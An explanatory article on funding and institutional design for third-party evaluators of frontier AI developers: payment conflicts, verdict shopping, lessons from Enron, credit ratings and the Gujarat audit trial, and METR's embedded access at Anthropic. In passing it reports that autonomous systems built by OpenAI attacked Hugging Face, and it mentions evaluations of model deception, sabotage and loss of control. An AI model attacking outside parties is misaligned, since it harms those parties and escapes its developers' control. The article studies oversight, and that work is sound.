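# Funding and institutional design of third-party AI evaluation and rating organisations

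## Who evaluates frontier AI developers and who pays them

In third-party AI evaluation, outside organisations test AI models and review the companies that build them. It mostly concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whose general-purpose models are among the most capable. These companies test their own models before release, but they earn money from releasing them, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. An outside evaluator can give a second opinion, but it needs money for salaries, computing power and access to the model, and the company under evaluation often provides one or more of these.

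Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people outside the developers worked full time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so they know the practice first-hand but also stand to gain if demand for it grows.

### Evaluation, audit and rating

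An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or how often it deceives its users.

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It includes both evaluation and verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Non-public information is essential to the definition because a reviewer who has only what the company publishes cannot tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Buck, in *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, makes a related distinction between generating new facts about a model and analysing evidence the company already holds. These jobs require different staff and different access.

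There were hardly any audits by this standard before 2026. In 2025 the nonprofit METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Audits were scarce partly because developers had made few claims precise enough to verify. Their safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and described their safeguards vaguely.

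A rating is a published grade or score that compares developers on a common set of criteria. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index all grade developers' public safety policies. Raters have made little use of non-public information, though the experts who score companies for the AI Safety Index probably draw on private knowledge. A rater can therefore work without the company's cooperation, which makes it easier to stay independent but leaves the rater with less evidence.

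### From internal test to system card

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model released in 2025 for anyone to download, shows the usual order of events. OpenAI first trained the model further to strengthen certain dangerous capabilities, as a malicious user might, and drafted risk assessments from the results. It then gave the drafts to outside reviewers, who sent back criticisms and recommendations. Finally, it released the model with a system card (which OpenAI called a model card), a document describing the model's behaviour, its risks and the tests used to assess them. Brundage and colleagues regard the exercise as a step beyond common practice because the reviewers saw unpublished drafts and commented on the company's process as well as on the model.

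More often, the outside evaluator tests only the model. The developer gives the evaluator access to an early version through a programming interface, and the evaluator runs its own tasks on it. Access rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days. The British and American government institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, with deeper access than most private evaluators get. Brundage and colleagues report that such government testing found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is fairly good evidence that outside tests can change a product but weaker evidence that they can stop one.

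Developers write their own system cards, so they decide how much the public learns about outside evaluations. Some cards name the evaluators. Others mention them only in general terms, which leaves readers unable to find out who paid them. Google DeepMind, for example, frequently mentions third-party assessment but does not typically say who carried it out. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a disclosure checklist to remedy this. The checklist draws on 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and covers the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the resources and access available, the integrity of the process and any arrangements for review.

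### The evaluators and their money

Nonprofits do much of the specialised private evaluation work. METR is best known for testing how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research tests for deception, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce concentrates on methods for examining models' internal workings. These nonprofits are tiny compared with the companies they test. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had far fewer resources. University groups, including Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Princeton's HAL, build and run public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions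 or tasks. Commercial evaluators range from specialist security firms such as Irregular to the consultancy Accenture, which entered the field in September 2026 through an agreement with Anthropic.

Public budgets fund the government institutes. Private evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues, generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. A single test often has several payers, because designing it, running it and supplying the model are separate costs. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to arrange and fund the design alone: a government agency designs the test, a government works with a contractor, a third party designs it on a grant, or the AI company designs it directly.

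The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 combined several sources of support. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, reports that the two government institutes used benchmarks it had funded, including LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. Taxpayers paid the institutes' staff, and the developers supplied the models. Donors also fund evaluations for European regulators. Founders Pledge, which directs the giving of entrepreneurs, lists a $200,000 grant to the nonprofit Apart Research for a six-month task force that runs manipulation evaluations for the EU AI Office.

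Developers also buy evaluation directly, for reasons that have little to do with public accountability. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work. A network of external testers tries to provoke new failures ("red teaming"), specialist bodies such as the government institutes assess particular risks, and independent researchers develop better methods, sometimes with OpenAI funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that developers may want a test designed for a specialised field, or extra staff during a busy period of testing. Evaluators hired as extra staff work more like contractors than examiners.

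An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to its sources of income. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes research on AI progress, also sells work to industry and charges at least as much as consultants do. It spends the profits mainly on its public research and has committed to disclosing its sponsorship agreements. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry that a list of its customers would not show. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats both selling services to a developer and being paid for the evaluation itself as possible conflicts of interest.

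### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still need the developer's goodwill. Companies typically invite or hire the outsiders who evaluate their non-public systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the company controls the terms either way. It holds the data, logs and model, so it largely decides what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public can read.

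Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, they can send inputs and study outputs, much as a customer can. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and "white-box" access includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Evaluators can also be given training data, internal documents and versions of the model with the safeguards removed. As of January 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, and even that was unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe query limits so low that they hampered testing, and models that changed partway through an evaluation, which invalidated earlier results.

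The need for computing power creates a second tie between evaluators and developers. Running a frontier model through thousands of long tasks is expensive, and evaluators generally have a fraction of the developer's computing budget. Free queries or computing credits from the developer save evaluators money. This support may not appear in the accounts as a payment, but an evaluator that relies on it would have to find the same sum elsewhere if the developer withdrew it.

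An evaluator may also need the developer's permission to publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and this would be true whoever paid METR's salaries.

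Evaluators have a motive for caution, since a harsh report might lose them access to the next model. Gyges (2026) makes this argument most forcefully in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's own disclosures mention strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, as well as a research centre that it shares with staff from AI labs. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR's voluntary disclosure counts somewhat in its favour but does not remove the ties.

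How much the motive changes findings is much less clear. Brundage and colleagues write only that evaluators "may face implicit pressure", which they infer from the incentives. Readers would struggle to detect softened findings because they never see what the evaluator might have written without that pressure.

Evaluators have tried to define how much dependence on frontier companies is acceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside frontier companies keep full editorial control. It also asks that frontier companies not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on their findings. The letter does not rule out a flat fee from the company. Its signatories evidently consider control over the findings a greater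 danger than payment itself.

### What system cards reveal about funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping study from 2026, is the most direct attempt to trace this money. It maps 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, identifying who performed each evaluation and who funded that evaluator.

Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166 with an outside evaluator, or about two per card. The same outside evaluators test models from several developers, so there are fewer separate organisations than outside evaluations. In some cases, developers fund the evaluators that help test their models.

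Funding for outside evaluators came repeatedly from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Even if funding links were assigned at random, a few funders would have more than their share by luck. The researchers found that the actual links were more concentrated than chance would produce, by a statistically significant margin.

Comparison with chance is a weak test, though, because donors and companies choose whom to fund, and funding in a young field with few large donors would probably be concentrated even if everyone behaved properly. The result does not show that funders influenced any finding, but it does support a concern that outside evaluation is fragile. If a few sources pay for most of it, one donor's change of priorities could remove a good part of it, and evaluators that look independent of each other may have to please the same funders.

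The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. When Google DeepMind cites an outside test without naming the tester, readers cannot use the model card to trace who paid for it. The study would understate the amount of outside evaluation if some tests went undisclosed, and overstate its independence if some payments from developers did. Counting citations also doesn't measure effort, since a quick benchmark run and a long investigation each count once. The 68% figure is therefore best read as a description of what developers report, and the true division of labour could differ a good deal. The researchers conclude that the field needs more transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect the parties.

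### From pilots to public commitments, 2023 to 2026

Outside testing for dangerous capabilities began as a favour between a few people. In early 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could act autonomously. In 2024, government institutes joined in by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and several countries set up an informal network of these institutes.

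During 2025, third-party evaluation expanded from testing models to reviewing companies' own risk assessments, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss and METR's review for Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also assessed each other's systems. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Almost all of this work remained voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked its signatories to undergo external evaluation if they could find qualified assessors, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it as of January 2026.

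American law was slower to require outside evaluation than disclosure. When Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, California and New York already required frontier developers to test their models and publish safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic proposed also requiring them to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The following month, Illinois enacted a requirement for annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

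In the summer of 2026 it emerged that autonomous systems built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public alarm grew. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check safety practices and training as well as finished models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

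On 22 September OpenAI attached conditions, publishing the four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. The programme it announced in November was narrower than Altman had promised, as researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

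None of these pledges settled who should pay. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

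## How payment by the evaluated company can bias a finding

Unless a law or fund decides otherwise, a developer chooses and pays its evaluator. This developer-pays model is called "issuer pays" in credit rating and "auditee pays" in auditing. It can bias a finding even when the evaluator would never take a bribe, because an unfavourable finding could lose the evaluator next year's contract.

### The evaluator's calculation

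Suppose an evaluator has found something worrying and can either report it plainly or soften it. Softening it makes the developer more likely to hire the evaluator again. Call that rise in probability q, and call the value of the future fees V, so that the expected gain from leniency is qV. The evaluator also runs a risk. Call the chance that someone discovers the softened finding p, and call the resulting loss L, which might include other clients, a licence or the cost of a lawsuit. An evaluator that cares only about money gains from leniency when

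qV > pL

Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.3, V = $20 million, p = 0.1 and L = $40 million. The expected gain from leniency is $6 million and the expected loss is $4 million, leaving a net gain of $2 million, even though exposure would cost twice as much as the future contracts would bring in. The net gain would fall to zero if p rose to 0.15, L rose to $60 million, or q fell to 0.2, with the other values unchanged.

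If an outside body draws the evaluator by lot for every job, a lenient report no longer improves the evaluator's chance of getting the next one, so q is zero and so is the gain from leniency. Any real risk of exposure then makes honesty the better choice. This holds even if the developer still pays, provided the developer has no say in who receives the money.

A flat fee, which the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow, reduces the bias much less. It rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer still decides whether to hire the evaluator again next year, so q does not change. V also need not be money, since early access to the next model can be worth as much to an evaluator as a fee.

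The model leaves out conscience and self-deception. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, auditors can be biased without calculating that it benefits them, and penalties will deter this bias less, because people who believe they are being fair don't expect punishment.

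### Shopping for a verdict

A company can get a biased result from honest evaluators if it can choose which of their reports to publish. Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the company hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, it fails only when all three catch the problem. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the company gets an undeserved pass 27.1% of the time. With five evaluators, the figure is 41%.

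The same three evaluations would be very informative if the company had to publish all of them. All three would wrongly pass the model only one time in a thousand, so readers would almost always see at least one failure. Requiring companies to disclose every evaluation they commission would therefore help, regardless of who pays. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable result.

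Real evaluators' mistakes are not independent, because many evaluators use similar tests and would miss the same things. If their errors coincided perfectly, the company would gain nothing by hiring three instead of one. But a company that learns which evaluator is most lenient can hire only that one, and its chance of a favourable finding can then exceed 27.1%.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy trader Enron and also sold it consulting services. In February 2001 Andersen executives met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to CNN Money (2002), an internal message about the meeting mentioned Enron's off-balance-sheet partnerships and the conflict of interest of its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who managed one of them. The executives described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling", but they kept the client.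 Fox News (2015) reports that they estimated fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. At a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the chair put the damage at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion in wealth. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

The executives had weighed something close to qV against pL, and they badly underestimated pL because L turned out to be the loss of the whole firm. A severe penalty deters an evaluator only if it expects to suffer it. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued afterwards that Enron was a tiny client for a $10 billion organisation. Enron may have mattered little to the firm as a whole, but the career of the partner who ran its account probably depended on it far more.

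Enron is only one case, and people remember it because it ended in collapse. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen looked the other way so as not to upset a valuable client. That is probably right, but the record of the meeting shows only that Andersen considered the fees and the risks together, not that the fees changed a particular audit opinion. Andersen called the meeting a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*.

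Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that the act placed auditors under a nonprofit oversight body with powers to investigate and fine them, and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The act raised p and L and lowered V, but q remained because companies could still choose their auditors.

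### Credit ratings before and after 2008

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default. Banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. In the years before the financial crisis of 2008–2009, agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that then collapsed. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Notes Progress, Room for Improvement at Credit Rating Agencies* (2013) lists these ratings among the causes of the crisis.

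Kane (2020), in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, notes that a Senate report blamed both conflicts of interest and mathematical models built on inadequate data. Payment was therefore not the only possible cause of wrong ratings, since an agency using a bad model would have made errors regardless of who paid it.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help distinguish between the explanations. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had more accurate judgements available than the ratings it published. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed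 most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as qV predicts.

Congress came close to removing the issuer's choice of rating agency. A provision of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Senator Al Franken championed, required the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies centrally. The SEC was then to set up a system that would prevent issuers from selecting the agency that gave a structured product (a security built from a pool of loans) its first rating, but only as it found "necessary or appropriate" for the public interest or investors (U.S. Code, 2010).

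That qualification meant the SEC did not have to act. In December 2012 its staff recommended more research, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012). The staff were concerned, among other things, that issuers could still shop around by buying further ratings in addition to the assigned one. The SEC held a public roundtable in May 2013. In February 2020, nearly ten years after the Act, issuers were still choosing their agencies, and Kane, who then headed the SEC's credit ratings office, said that an advisory subcommittee was considering whether better payment models existed.

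The SEC had also tried a milder remedy, requiring issuers of structured products from 2009 to give other rating agencies the same information as the one they hired, so that those agencies could publish unsolicited ratings and expose inflated ones. By 2019 it had heard complaints that the programme was not working and ordered its staff to review it. Access to the information may not be enough if nobody pays the other agencies to use it.

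Changing who pays does not always help, because what matters is whether the payer loses money when the evaluator is wrong. Earlier research found that investor-paid ratings were more conservative than issuer-paid ones. But *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) finds that the private letter ratings American life insurers pay for are inflated. An agency discloses these ratings only to the investor who pays for them. Regulators make insurers hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, so a generous rating saves an insurer money. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted more often than comparable publicly rated bonds, by a margin equivalent to about three steps on the rating scale. The insurers that a proposed capital rule would hit hardest increased their use of private ratings the most. Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says*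 (2026) reports that researchers at Columbia Business School also found that such ratings understated risk.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, because random assignment can separate the effect of an auditor's incentives from the effect of the auditor's character. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. In the standard system, the plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

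The system had strong safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements at that price.

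Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half the plants in the new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
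- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the two sets of measurements agreed. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

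Many audit reports under the old system were false. Auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of plants, while repeat measurements put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely indicated compliance.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them. This is hard to explain if some auditors are simply honest and others are not. It also suggests that changing the incentives can weaken whatever psychological ties auditors have to their clients.

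Plants under the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on reporting, because much of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

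The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the legal limit barely changed. The way the regulator penalised plants explains this well. It reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants whose pollution was many times the limit, so plants a little above the limit had less reason to fear an honest audit. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

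The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial did not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant that still chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one even if a central pool pays, and a plant whose auditor is chosen by lottery can still offer a bribe if nobody checks the work. In the model, the lottery removes q, the repeat measurements raise p, and better pay raises L because an auditor who is struck off has more to lose. The trial is therefore strong evidence for combining these measures, but it provides little support for adopting a central pool by itself.

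In 2015 the regulator extended the approach across the state. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that plants pay a fixed price. The plants still pay for their audits, as banks pay fees to their regulators, but they no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

### Reputation as a check

Defenders of payment by the evaluated company can point out that a clean report is worth buying only if outsiders believe it, so an evaluator known for leniency has little to sell. Reputation enters the model through L, because exposure would cost the evaluator fees from all its clients. A large enough L would keep the evaluator honest without any lottery.

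The Gujarat data give this argument some support. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. The firms ranged from unbiased to grossly misleading. More accurate firms seemed to earn more, with audit fees 12% higher at the 75th percentile of accuracy than at the 25th, though with so few firms this could easily be chance. Plants with more accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide.

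Reputation therefore kept some honest auditors in business, but it did not make auditing accurate across the market. Of the 17 firms, 15 had average readings below the true level of pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. An auditor could also win customers among dirtier plants by being known as lenient.

Reputation also deters errors only if they are discovered. A second team can check a pollution reading within days, and a bond eventually defaults or pays out. If an evaluator wrongly reports that an AI model could not help someone build a biological weapon, years may pass without anyone trying, and nobody would discover the mistake. If an attack did follow, the evaluator could say that it had tested an earlier version, or that it had estimated a small risk and been unlucky. For the most severe harms, the probability of discovery, p, may be so low that the expected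 loss is small even if L, the loss from being discovered, is huge.

### A market of few developers and few evaluators

Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation should work better in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history is discouraging. Three agencies dominated the credit rating market, and their ratings still failed. The market for frontier AI evaluation has few evaluators and few companies to evaluate, which changes how reputation works there.

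An evaluator depends more on each client when there are few developers to evaluate. Enron's expected fees came to about 1% of the revenue of its auditor, Andersen, whereas an evaluator that earned equal fees from four frontier developers would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left. Some of the evaluator's staff may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove these conflicts of interest.

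The scarcity of evaluators can reduce this bias if developers must have an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues judge that outside organisations could not meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the most rigorous kind of audit at once. An evaluator with other clients waiting can risk offending one of them. But while evaluation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its evaluator can do without one or rely on its own tests.

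Even a developer with only two or three suitable evaluators to choose from can bias a finding, because it has so much say over what they assess. If it steers an evaluator towards the risks its model handles well, it may get a favourable report even when the evaluator is honest about everything it tested.

A lottery also works less well when there are few evaluators. If only two organisations can competently assess biological risk, each will meet the same developers repeatedly, no matter who makes the assignment. Changing evaluators often also creates extra work, because each new one needs time to learn the company's systems. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings, citing the time a financial auditor needs to learn a client's books. However, longer assignments give the two sides more time to grow close.

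The repeat measurement is probably the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. Two teams sampling the same chimney use the same instruments and compare their readings with the same legal limit. AI evaluators have few agreed methods, and their results vary with the version of the model and with how hard they try to draw out its abilities. If a second team found a danger that the first had missed, it might be impossible to tell whether the first team had been lenient or had just used a different technique. Checking would then catch fewer softened findings, and paying evaluators for agreement could reward them for missing the same dangers.

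The evidence from other industries is therefore stronger on the direction of the effect than on its size. In pollution auditing and credit rating, findings have tended to be more lenient when the evaluated company chose and paid the evaluator, and there is no obvious reason why AI would be different. But the evidence doesn't justify expecting reform of AI evaluation to cut false reports by 80%. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the measurements, and no one has documented anything comparable among frontier AI evaluators. Many of those evaluators are nonprofits whose staff took the job because they worry about AI risk. This may make them harder to sway, but it could also give them biases unrelated to developers' money.

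### Alternatives to payment by the developer

Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for contracts from the companies under review could reduce AI auditing to "rubber stamping". In Appendix G of *Frontier AI Auditing* they list other ways to pay:

- insurers pay the auditors;
- a regulator administers a pool of money;
- businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors pay;
- an industry body or independent organisation administers a levy on the whole industry;
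- a hybrid combines several of these.

They argue that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They favour insurers because an insurer needs an accurate estimate of the risks it covers. This is true of a company that must pay out when an AI system causes harm. But the life insurers in Drexler and Polacek's study paid for ratings and benefited when those ratings were too generous. An AI insurer could have a similar incentive if regulators let it hold less capital whenever an evaluator declared a developer safe.

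Developers are so much richer than their evaluators that even a small levy on developers could pay for a large expansion of auditing. But Brundage and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well any of these alternatives work, and they don't recommend one over the others until there is more research.

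## Evaluators hired or hosted by the developer

Most of these alternatives were still proposals in late 2026, and outside evaluation of frontier models rested largely on private contracts. A developer either hired an evaluator or hosted one that took no fee but relied on the developer for models, computers and cooperation. The newest contracts were for embedded evaluators, outsiders who are promised access similar to an employee's inside the company's offices. With or without a fee, the contract determines what the evaluator can see, what it can publish and what happens when the two sides disagree.

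### From invitation to publication

An engagement usually begins when the company chooses an evaluator and proposes a subject, so the company can settle much of the scope at the start. According to Constantin's summary of the priorities OpenAI published in September 2026, the company wants outsiders to assess its safety cases (structured arguments that it is managing the risks of some activity adequately), attack its safeguards, and test how AI agents behave when they run into access controls. These are sensible subjects, but an evaluator who thinks the worst risk lies elsewhere has to persuade OpenAI to widen the scope.

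The two sides then negotiate terms. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the project and negotiating the agreements. METR also offered the companies a "silent exit option", which let a company leave without public notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR offered this partly because it depends on good working relationships with companies. The option probably helped to recruit four competitors at once, but it means that readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew.

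Evaluators who are given access must also keep information confidential. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but it also prevents most of METR's own staff from checking the work.

Evaluators often need the company's help to test a model. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the early tests of Claude by METR's predecessor, ARC Evals. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be simple, but it ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering support, which took people away from its own evaluations. ARC had kept the details of its approach from Anthropic to avoid compromising the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have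 helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known its aims. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between hiding its tests from the company and getting its help to make them harder.

The company normally sees a draft before the public does. METR sent the four participants in its *Frontier Risk Report* a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made minor edits in response.

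METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, which METR thought too small and too loosely worded to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response, so it wrote an updated review, but it published both versions and recommended that people read the original. The original criticism therefore stayed public even if Anthropic corrected its report.

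METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion. The episode is good evidence that a hosted evaluator can publish an unflattering review and be invited back. It is weaker evidence about evaluators that depend on fees, because METR takes no payment from AI companies, and Anthropic had less to lose from a review that accepted its main conclusion.

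Redaction is usually the last step and can remove a great deal. Anthropic, for example, cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its October 2026 assessment. METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Readers would have gained most from seeing this kind of evidence, since another expert might have read it differently. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted only the redactions it judged relevant to its conclusions about risk and left others unmentioned.

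The public can learn something new even from a heavily redacted report. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

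The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. AP (2026) reported for a general audience the headline result that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

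### Anthropic's agreements with METR, SecureBio and Accenture

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace but pays METR no fee. Companies have supported METR in kind by giving it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

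The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

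These categories look much narrower than Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from the assessment METR published in November. The embedded team's first reports will show whether the difference matters in practice, since much of the evidence about how fast a company is progressing could arguably count as information about its architectures.

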